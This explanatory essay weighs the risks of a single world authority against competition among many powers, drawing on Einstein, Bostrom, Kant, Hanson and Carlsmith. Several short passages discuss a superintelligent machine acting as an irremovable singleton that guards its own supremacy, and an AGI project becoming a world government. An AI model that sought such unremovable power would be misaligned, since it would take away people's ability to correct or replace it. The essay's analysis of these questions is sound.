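# Central control or many independent powers: the risks of each for the long-run future

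## What are the two dangers, and why does avoiding one risk the other?

People who think about humanity's long-run future, meaning the centuries and millennia ahead, worry about two opposite dangers in how power is divided. Competition among many independent powers may lead to war, ruin or a future that none of them chose. A single authority ruling everyone may become a permanent tyranny, or it may stop improving because it has no rival to overtake or correct it. The usual remedy for the first danger is an authority strong enough to overrule every country, but creating one could bring about the second. Philosophers have argued about versions of this problem since at least the eighteenth century, and it became a practical matter in 1945.

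A few months after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein proposed in *Control of Atomic Bomb* that the United States give the secret of the bomb to a world government. The United States, the Soviet Union and Great Britain would found it and hand over all their military strength to it, and smaller nations could join or stay out. It would have power over all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing a majority and creating the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein wrote "Of course I do" in answer to whether he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, and that if nations did not agree on a world government, one of them would eventually impose its own by conquest.

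Einstein's proposal suggests how central control could go wrong. He said Argentina and Spain had to be dealt with, but excused minority rule in the Soviet Union because he thought it didn't threaten peace. He may have been right about all three, but someone has to decide which governments threaten peace, and under his plan the body that decided would also hold nearly all the major weapons.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed a narrower plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would hold a worldwide monopoly on most of the important work in atomic energy. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he insisted that violators be punished immediately and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the United States would destroy its own bombs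 only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted prohibition first and inspection afterwards, with the veto intact. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly.

So Washington saw the authority as a way to end an arms race, while Moscow saw it as a body under American influence that nobody could refuse. The Soviet complaint was partly tactical. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given it up. A fairer plan might well have failed too. The arms race went ahead. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads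 in January 2026. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia and the last to limit the number of such weapons, expired in February 2026, according to the broadcaster DW.

### What counts as one power

Much of the modern argument uses the term *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Baruch's authority would not have met this definition, because it would have governed one technology and left armies, taxes and borders to the states, but Einstein's would have come much closer.

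The opposite of a singleton is a *multipolar world*, which has several independent powers at the highest level, none of them able to control the rest. A *world government* is a state with a monopoly of legitimate force over all of human civilisation. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) uses the phrase more loosely, for any arrangement that unites humankind under one common political authority.)

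Bostrom's term "singleton" covers more than world government. A superintelligent machine would qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. So could a moral code that enforces itself. For example, a code might require its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders benefit from joining, and eventually everybody joins. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, though this uses the word "agency" very loosely.

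The concept of a singleton is broad, so an argument about one kind may not hold for another. The complaint that a world government would be slow and bureaucratic may not apply to a machine that enforces a handful of rules. And a proof that some singleton could end arms races would not show that an elected world parliament could.

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global *coordination problems*, situations in which each actor, following its own incentives, helps produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. A singleton might still use this ability badly. For example, a world dictator could end every arms race and also starve half the population.

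*Pluralism* is the coexistence of groups that live by different values and make their own decisions, with or without an authority above them. *Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes almost impossible to change for a very long time. *Stagnation* is a long halt or decline in a society's ability to innovate and adapt. A society can stagnate without lock-in, and when there are many societies, another usually overtakes it.

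### Bostrom's list of gains and costs

Bostrom names four coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. The first is arms races, which cost a great deal even when no war follows. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described how they work. A standing army looks like a constant threat to neighbouring states, so they enlarge their own armies. The expense mounts until peace becomes more of a burden than a short war, and then some state attacks to be rid of the burden. War can therefore break out even if no state wanted one at the outset. Under a singleton, this cycle can't start because there are no rival armies.

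Space might produce a similar race. If several groups can settle other star systems, each has a reason to seize what it can before the others do. They may then burn through resources that all of them could have used, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts.

Extreme inequality is the oddest item on the list, because Bostrom concedes that it might itself produce a singleton. He imagines that one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of the world's resources. His remedy is an earlier and better singleton, which could share the benefits more fairly because it would exist before anyone had the lead. This is a good argument for people who expect a singleton anyway and want to choose which one, but it is less persuasive for those who think a rough balance of power can last.

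Bostrom's remaining problem is selection among competing groups. The traits that help a group survive and multiply will spread, and he sees no firm reason to think they will always be traits anyone values. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance through taxes or prohibitions, so that the ways of life people care about also last.

Despite these gains, a singleton could go bad. States go bad too, but when a singleton does, the whole civilisation goes bad with it because, as Bostrom puts it, all the eggs are in one basket.

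A bad singleton is dangerous not only because of its size but also because nothing outside it can limit the damage. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, inventions arrive from elsewhere, and reformers and revolutionaries can point to neighbours that are doing better. Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would remove all of these limits at once. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* puts great weight on emigration. Its author, who detests nationalism and wants free migration, opposes a global state because people could no longer move to another government's territory, and governments would no longer have to compete for them.

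Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. That is possible, but people most need this protection under a bad singleton, which has every reason to shut such variety down.

Bureaucracy is a lesser drawback, and only some singletons would have it. Adding a world administration to the national ones would waste some effort. Whether that waste exceeds the gains depends on how the singleton governs, what technology it has, and how severe the problems are that only a singleton could solve. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to meddling, as large human organisations often are.

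If one nation tries to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power, the attempt may cause the very catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published twelve days after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell (1945) hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish a peaceful hegemony over everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau had argued two centuries earlier that only a revolution could bring about a proposed federation of Europe, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming can also be costly and dangerous.

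How serious the dangers of central control are depends heavily on whether people could undo it later. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, suggests that one with good enough surveillance and mind-control technology might be stable forever.

### How many, how varied, how reversible

Debates about "one power or many" tend to treat three questions as one: how many powers stand at the top, how much variety exists beneath them, and whether anyone can reverse the arrangement later. The answers vary independently, as four imaginary worlds show.

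| Arrangement | Powers at the top | Variety beneath | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world republic | One | Wide or narrow, depending on what the majority leaves to local choice | Depends on the constitution and on whether rulers obey it |
| World dictatorship | One | Probably narrow, though a dictator who wants only obedience might tolerate local customs | By revolt or a failed succession, unless technology rules these out |
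| Minimal rule-enforcer | One | Very wide | Possibly never |
| Rival dictatorships | Several | Narrow within each, some between them | More openings, such as defeat, bankruptcy or a neighbour's example |

Bostrom describes a minimal rule-enforcer, a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays so far in the background that people hardly notice it in daily life. They could live in thousands of different ways under it but would have no means of removing it. This singleton would not make everyone alike, but the objection that its mistakes would be permanent remains serious. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* entry distinguishes these two objections as the homogeneity argument and the tyranny argument, though people surprisingly often confuse them.

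A world of rival dictatorships is multipolar, but ordinary people in it may have no more freedom than they would under a single dictator, especially if each regime seals its borders and copies the others' methods of control. Having several powers keeps outside correction possible, but that correction may never come, and life may be bad under all of them.

Whether central control can be reversed depends partly on its design, and designers disagree about whether it should be reversible. Einstein did not want it to be. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reproduces part of a 1947 article in which he said that no country should have the right to secede from the world government, and accepted that this might mean civil war. His position is understandable, because a country that could leave could also rearm.

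Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) leans the other way, in a setting that Einstein could not have had in mind. It tentatively argues that if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board), could gain such a lead that it became a world government in practice, the case is stronger for having a coalition of democracies run the project. The coalition would work under an explicitly interim agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years. The satellite organisation Intelsat began under an arrangement of that kind. The commitment would be difficult to enforce, because somebody must be able to hold the strongest party to it, and if the project has become more powerful than the rest of the world, only the coalition's own members could do so. The proposal relies on them to resist any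 member that turns authoritarian.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Kant faced the same dilemma. He thought that states without a common law over them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, and that the rational solution is therefore a world republic. Because states refuse to accept one, he settled for an alliance to avert war, though he admitted that fighting might still break out at any time. But he also preferred separate states to their fusion under one superpower. He argued that laws weaken as a government extends further, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Despotism can produce a sort of peace by sapping everyone's energies, but Kant wanted a peace that rests on lively competition between peoples of roughly equal strength.

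In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Bo Fang finds in Kant's writings two reasons why a world state would be more prone to despotism than an ordinary one. First, a ruler with rivals needs wealth to be strong, and enterprise produces little wealth without some freedom, so the ruler has to allow people some. A world state has no rivals, so its ruler lacks that pressure. Second, citizens restrain power by arguing about it in public, and they will not keep doing so for long when decisions are remote and abstract and have no visible effect on their lives.

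Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, challenges the standard view that Kant rejected the ideal of a world federation. According to Fang, she takes the passage about despotism to oppose only the violent creation of a world state. Fang replies that Kant thought civil societies had usually begun in violence, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic. The argument from rivalry does not depend on which reading of Kant is right, and it closely resembles Bostrom's point about the correctives that a singleton would lose.

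In another essay, which Fang quotes, Kant wrote that the danger of war was the only thing in his day that moderated despotism. If so, the rivalry that restrains rulers also gets their subjects killed, and a world that abolishes the danger of war loses that restraint. Keeping the restraint may be far more destructive now, with some twelve thousand nuclear warheads in the world, than it was when wars were fought with muskets and cannon.

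To stop ruinous competition, the world needs a power that can overrule every competitor, at least on the matters that could ruin everyone, but correcting that power when it goes wrong requires people it cannot simply overrule. Much of the disagreement over this trade-off is about facts. As Democracy Without Borders observes, the claim that a world state would have to degenerate into tyranny or civil war depends on assumptions about how politics works, and so does the claim that independent powers must sooner or later destroy each other. Someone who loves liberty can favour a central authority, believing that competition will otherwise destroy everyone, and someone who dreads war can oppose one for fear of a permanent world tyranny. They disagree about how much independence the world can give up to prevent ruinous competition before it loses the means of recovering from a bad ruler.

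## Would unchecked competition destroy what people value?

Farming spread over most of the world even though early farmers seem to have lived worse than the hunter-gatherers they displaced, with poorer diets and more disease. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses this as a historical case of competition taking humanity somewhere it had not chosen to go. Farming got more food out of a given piece of land, so farming societies supported more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to decide. A band that foresaw this and refused to plant would probably have lost its land to neighbours who did.

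Unchecked competition could destroy what people value without anyone intending it. Groups differ in how they live, and some of those differences affect how fast they grow. Each group passes on its way of life by raising children, conquering others or being imitated. Eventually the fastest-growing ways of life become nearly universal, and whatever slowed growth has mostly disappeared, however much people loved it. The process stalls if groups stop differing in ways that affect growth, or if they can't pass on their ways of life reliably.

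Assadi calls the outcome an *evolutionary future*, one that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He compares it with what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have steered the world deliberately. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, and neither does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future can be good or bad. Allan Dafoe coined the term *value erosion* for the bad case, the lasting loss of what people care about because competition rewards those who give it up.

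Farming is a better example of an evolutionary future than of value erosion. It harmed the health of many generations, but farming societies eventually produced the wealth, literacy and long lives that most people have now. A forager of ten thousand years ago might have rejected the change, though someone alive today because of antibiotics may be glad it happened. So the case shows that competition can override what people want for millennia, but not that the result stays worse forever.

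Farming's dominance ended when industry changed which practices won. Assadi suggests two ways a future outcome could be more permanent. Technology may eventually stop advancing, in which case no later revolution would dislodge the practices winning at that point. Or competition may change what people want, so that even if they later gain the power to choose, they will choose according to those changed values.

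### What a small difference in growth does

Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it can and grows continuously at 3% a year. The other spends more on music, long holidays and care for the old, and grows at 2%. After *t* years the first has e^(0.03*t*) times what it started with and the second has e^(0.02*t*) times, so the slower group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + e^(0.01*t*)).

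If two groups start out equal and one grows a percentage point faster per year, compounded continuously, the faster group will be about 148 times (e^5) as large after 500 years. The slower group will then hold about 0.7% of the total. Only the gap between the rates matters, so growth of 13% and 12% would give the same shares.

The general rule is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses it to model how groups with different values spread:

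d*x*/d*t* = *x* (*f* − *f̄*),

where *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is its own rate of growth and *f̄* is the average rate. A group that grows more slowly than average shrinks as a share, even if it is growing.

In the example, the slower group does very well in absolute terms. Its resources grow by a factor of about 22,000 in those 500 years, while the faster group's grow by a factor of more than three million.

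If the faster group's growth is taxed by one percentage point from the start, both groups grow at 2% and each keeps half of the total for as long as the tax lasts. If the tax starts only in year 500, it holds the slower group's share at 0.7%. The tax is also wasteful if the proceeds vanish, since it slows the faster group's growth by a third and helps the slower group only by preserving its relative position.

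A much smaller tax works if the slower group receives the money. Say that the faster group pays 0.1% of its resources each year. Once it is nine times as large as the slower group, that payment is worth 0.9% of the slower group's resources, which lifts the slower group's growth from 2% to 2.9%. The taxed group also grows at 2.9%, so the shares settle at 90% and 10%. (In general, the slower group's final share is the tax divided by the gap in growth.)

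| Years elapsed | Slower group's share, no tax | With a one-point tax | With a 0.1-point tax paid to the slower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 50% | 15% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 10% |

In the very long run, the slower group is richer under the small transfer than under the large tax, because 10% of something growing at 2.9% eventually exceeds half of something growing at 2%. The calculation assumes fixed growth rates, which no real society has kept for a thousand years. But it shows that small differences can be decisive if they persist, and that small interventions can offset them if somebody can make everyone pay.

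### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applies this mechanism to minds, though he doesn't predict that his scenarios will happen. He argues that evolution's past success in producing consciousness, language and science is poor evidence that it will go on producing good things, because observers exist only where evolution succeeded. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, every thinking observer would still find a long record of progress behind them.

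Bostrom's first scenario begins with *uploading*, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Uploads can copy themselves, and in time engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload then finds it cheaper to rent a specialised module for arithmetic than to do its own, and the same is true of language and eventually of deciding what to do with its life. Uploads that outsource more earn more and make more copies. The result may be a rich and highly organised economy made of components that nobody has reason to think are conscious. Bostrom fears that nobody would be there to benefit from this wealth, but he has no objection to minds made of silicon.

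In the second scenario, consciousness survives but its pleasures disappear. Humour, games, friendship and love helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will remain an advantage. The fittest worker of the future may be one that does dull, repetitive work without pause and wants nothing else.

Evolution has always produced extravagance, which suggests that fun could survive competition. Peacocks grow tails and people throw parties partly because only the fit can spare the resources, so the display is an honest signal of fitness. Bostrom gives three reasons why fun may not survive this way. First, much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank lender today relies on financial statements more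 than on a borrower's watch. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves, such as macho posturing that ends in gang violence.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which the uploads that keep their pastimes could be outcompeted. Their rivals might take their resources until they die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of everything dwindles, as the slower group's does in the example above. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the winners use up space, energy and matter that could have supported better lives. Whether one agrees depends on what one wants from the future. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible will regret the loss of the other 99.3%, while someone who mainly wants a flourishing human culture to exist somewhere may find 22,000 times today's wealth enough.

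The simplest remedy would be to stop the dangerous kinds of mind from arising, but Bostrom thinks bans can help only in particular cases, such as against building powerful AI hostile to human values. Error-correcting codes could make copying nearly perfect, so random mutation need not be a problem. But minds also change by learning, enhancing themselves and recombining modules, often unpredictably, and only a society that never changed could rule all that out. Some people alive now would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way of making them disappear.

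He therefore proposes to change what succeeds through a tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for fuller minds. This would leave outsourcing in place where it is most productive, while a complete ban would lose its benefits. Many unconscious systems would be harmless or useful, and even a robot that owned property might increase total resources enough to leave conscious minds better off. The policy only has to stop the resources of minds worth caring about from shrinking towards nothing.

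An economist might ask why this needs a policy. People who value leisure and consciousness can pay for them out of their own pockets. Bostrom has three doubts about leaving it to the market:

- Property rights may fail. Powerful competitors could seize what the others own, or get the law rewritten in their favour, and no property rights yet cover the unclaimed resources of space.
- Values may leak away. If a few people or their descendants in each generation turn into pure competitors and fewer turn back, the original population drains away without anyone stealing anything.
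- Everybody may leave the cost to others. A million people might all want conscious, playful minds to exist in the distant future, but each one's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

The second doubt seems the hardest to answer with better markets, because every individual transaction along the way could be voluntary.

Bostrom then argues that only a singleton could run such a policy. A country that taxed its most productive members to support the others would fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would resume between countries. By the calculation above, this can be very slow. Two groups sharing the small transfer grow together at 2.9%, and if an equally large outsider grows at 3%, they take 5,000 years to fall to 0.7% of the total. Such a slow decline may be acceptable, at least for a while. But Bostrom adds that powers which foresee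 defeat may abandon their pastimes long before it arrives, and that a population of uploads could go through many generations very quickly.

Bostrom considers an alternative in which the groups fight. Unlike plants or animals, advanced minds could form alliances and perhaps bind themselves to them permanently, so some playful minds might negotiate a place on the winning side. But an alliance that wins and then enforces its laws forever is a singleton, and war is a more destructive way to create one. Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton could raise the risk of permanent worldwide oppression.

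### Races nobody wants, and values that lose

Competition can also ruin people whose values never change. Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects cases in which everyone hates a system but nobody can leave it. One is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farms install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, earning $999 while the others earn $699. Other farmers notice and switch theirs off too. By the time 400 have done so, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone cooperated, and those still filtering earn $300. A voluntary pact fails for the same reason, since a farmer earns the most by staying out while everyone else keeps it.

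*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change a lot. In the lake example, a farm without a filter costs its owner $1 a month and the other owners $999 in total. If being 95% selfish means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, a filter is worth about $51 a month to its owner but costs $300. Farmers would need to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to install one. So a little kindness is enough where the remedy is cheap and the harm large, but not in this lake. The better answer to Alexander's example is a rule that every farm must filter, which all thousand owners would have reason to vote for.

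Such a vote would not help against a competitor who likes the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, thinks that discussions of the subject, including Alexander's, often fail to distinguish this situation from one in which all sides would prefer to slow down. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would benefit both. Carlsmith contrasts this with agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, because they value going fast. Better treaties may therefore solve the fish farmers' problem without restraining locusts.

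### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition might be least limited in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this competition, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Colonists send out "seeds" to distant "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Waiting longer before launching gives a colony more resources and therefore more seeds, but delays its expansion. Flying further spreads colonies over a greater distance, but more seeds die on the way.

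The model reduces this to one number, the seeds that each colony can expect to deliver to the next destination:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

*R* is the resources the colony has left after building its launch facility, *C* is the resources needed to make one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, selection favours the strategy with the highest average speed that keeps *G* at one or more. That speed is the distance a seed travels divided by the time from one landing to the next, including the wait before launch.

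Suppose a colony waits longer than it needs to, until it can launch 1,000 seeds, and one in 200 survives, giving it five daughter colonies. A rival that launches as soon as it has 200 seeds founds only one on average, but reaches the next star sooner. Over many generations, the lineages at the frontier are those that put everything into speed and leave exactly one successor on average. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

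This conclusion depends on Hanson's stated assumptions. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony acts on its own. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first, and that colonisation has gone on long enough, over a large enough distance, for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave. He treats technology as fixed and leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, which he thinks may be the most serious omission.

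Hanson's wildfire may not start under different assumptions. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists make many short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to work. If settlers can cross very long distances directly, there are few generations, and the pressure might lead to different strategies. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that the pressure would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior of each region fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for very long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model to see. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) made the colonists' character depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The 1998 paper is best read as an account of what happens without that coordination.

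### Can patient people keep their values?

People with good values might survive such a race by copying the winners and postponing the good things. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to Paul Christiano, who elaborated it the following year. Crawford quotes Christiano's summary: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives has as much reason as a locust to expand quickly, because any resources the locust takes first are lost to them. They can expand at nearly full speed and create those lives once the race is over, since the instruction to do so adds almost nothing to a spacecraft's weight.

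By this reply, the slower of the two groups above should forgo its music and holidays, grow at 3%, and keep its half. After 500 years it would own 148 times as much as if it had relaxed from the start. This is a strong answer to Bostrom, whose scenarios mostly assume that people pursue what they value now and grow more slowly as a result. People with enough foresight could put off those pursuits.

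But waiting to spend works only if the race ends. If the patient group begins to spend in year 500 while its rival continues to reinvest, its share starts to fall just as it would have in year one. In Shulman's setting the race does end, because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel. Assadi adds that the same expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, after which no rival could reach them. Before then, a patient group can safely spend only if defence is much easier than attack. Its members must also give up present pleasures for a very distant future, which Assadi calls uncertain, and after a million years of self-denial they may have forgotten why they were saving.

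Carlsmith discusses this reply as the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that good agents can adopt whatever strategy works for their rivals. The assumption fails whenever the winning strategy destroys what the good agents care about. If burning an entire galaxy makes the next trip 1% faster, a locust, which cares only about spreading, will burn it, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy has a reason to hold back. Rivals may also lie, steal or run an economy on suffering, which puts a decent agent who refuses to do these things at a disadvantage. Some rivals may make no effort to keep their values stable because they don't mind if their descendants want something else. Others may win by being reckless.

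Crawford worries mainly that altruists who care about the long run will have equally patient rivals, since Nazis and religious extremists also care about the distant future. In one of his simulations, the altruists start as 1% of the population and multiply by 1.5 at each step, fanatics start as 0.2% and multiply by 1.8, and everyone else's numbers stay constant. The altruists rise to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over. He admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but finds it equally implausible that the altruists would always outpace every such group. He also argues that thoughtful altruists may hesitate to act because they know how uncertain they are about consequences and their own values. While they deliberate, people who care only about the next few years can reshape the distant future by accident.

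The patience reply refutes the claim that competition must eliminate everything except the desire to compete, but it doesn't show that good values will prevail or even keep their share.

### How bad would it be, and how soon?

Even a world shaped completely by selection might contain much of value. Hanson doesn't regard a highly competitive future as clearly bad. Assadi reports that futurists are divided, citing the dispute between Hanson and two critics, Bryan Caplan and Scott Alexander, over the quality of life in the economy of copied human minds that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* (2016). The present world is largely a product of evolution and has plenty of good in it. But Assadi argues that fitness and goodness are different properties, and that nobody has shown they are perfectly correlated. If the best possible future is vastly better than a decent one, an imperfect correlation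 could still mean losing most of the value that was possible.

Carlsmith reasons that locusts would need to be extremely intelligent and keep learning to cross space and defeat rivals. If a mind's ability to model itself and the world is enough to make it conscious, the locusts' world would be full of conscious beings and Bostrom's uninhabited economy could not arise, but nobody knows whether it is enough. Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure would survive, and notes that cooperation between useful partners does nothing for the weak. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but agreed that serious precautions would be necessary unless space combat favoured the defender strongly enough. Carlsmith thinks unconstrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that we shouldn't simply let it run.

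Secure property could protect a minority even in a harsh world. Bostrom allows that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the damage to resources that the less competitive minds never owned. The slower group in the example would then keep its 0.7% and its enormous wealth. But it would depend on courts and police while others controlled 99.3% of the resources, and the foragers' experience is discouraging. According to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), farmers often displaced less densely populated societies violently. Assadi's example of foragers who kept their way of life is the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. The sea protected them because farmers couldn't yet cross it.

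Much of modern life doesn't look like a struggle in which only the fittest practices survive. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes those countries less competitive. Old constitutions and religious customs persist for centuries without any obvious advantage. Bostrom observes that few people donate to sperm and egg banks, even though they could leave far more descendants by doing so.

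Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people can now afford to do things that don't pay because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for any set of institutions to win out before the rules change again, but selection would have time to finish if progress slowed.

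The first reason assumes that population grows whenever it can, but people in rich countries currently show little sign of wanting that. Bostrom replies that this reluctance is temporary, since people who inherit a strong wish for children will leave more descendants. If minds can be copied, this limit on growth might disappear at once. He imagines a population of uploads that doubles within days, which would soon bankrupt any guaranteed minimum income scheme. Expansion into space would not keep pace either, because even at the speed of light, the resources within reach grow far more slowly than an exponentially growing population. A population growing at 1% a year increases by a factor of about 10^43 in ten thousand years.

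Among ordinary humans, competition may take a very long time to erode what people value. *Fireside Friday* notes that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, and concludes that "the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter". It makes this claim about global history, and adds that rising populations did press on resources in particular regions. So for anyone planning over centuries, value erosion is mainly a danger if technology produces minds that copy and change quickly, or if civilisation lasts long enough for slow pressures to add up.

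Technology might also give people more control. Assadi suggests that AI systems with stable goals could preserve a society's values without the losses that come with death and succession, and that reliable lie detection might make agreements easier to keep. In his view, escaping an evolutionary future requires a world government, very strong coordination between independent powers, or a large and lasting advantage for defence. He warns that trying to bring one of these about may accomplish little, because if competition does determine the course of history, present-day decisions to resist it probably have less effect than people think.

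Resisting competition could also do harm. Carlsmith says that since locusts won't agree to stop, others would have to prevent them from arising or growing powerful, perhaps by restricting reproduction, space settlement or technical progress. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Even a small tax on growth, which sounds much gentler, would require someone able to collect it from everyone and to decide which ways of life pay it and which receive it.

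## Could new technology make weak central control fatal?

A single invention could devastate civilisation within days if it made mass destruction easy, whereas competition may take many centuries to erode what people value. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a world with such an invention could reliably protect itself only with far stronger policing within countries and far stronger authority over them. If he is right, a world of independent powers may be safe only until someone makes such an invention.

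Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not through especially careful or wise technology policy.

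Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why. If the American government closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Soon any inventive student could destroy a city, and a few people would do it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning them. Bostrom calls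 this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

### The hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

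- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

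"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government. Many people would accept a lot of either to stop whole regions from being repeatedly destroyed.

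He sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage comes about.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
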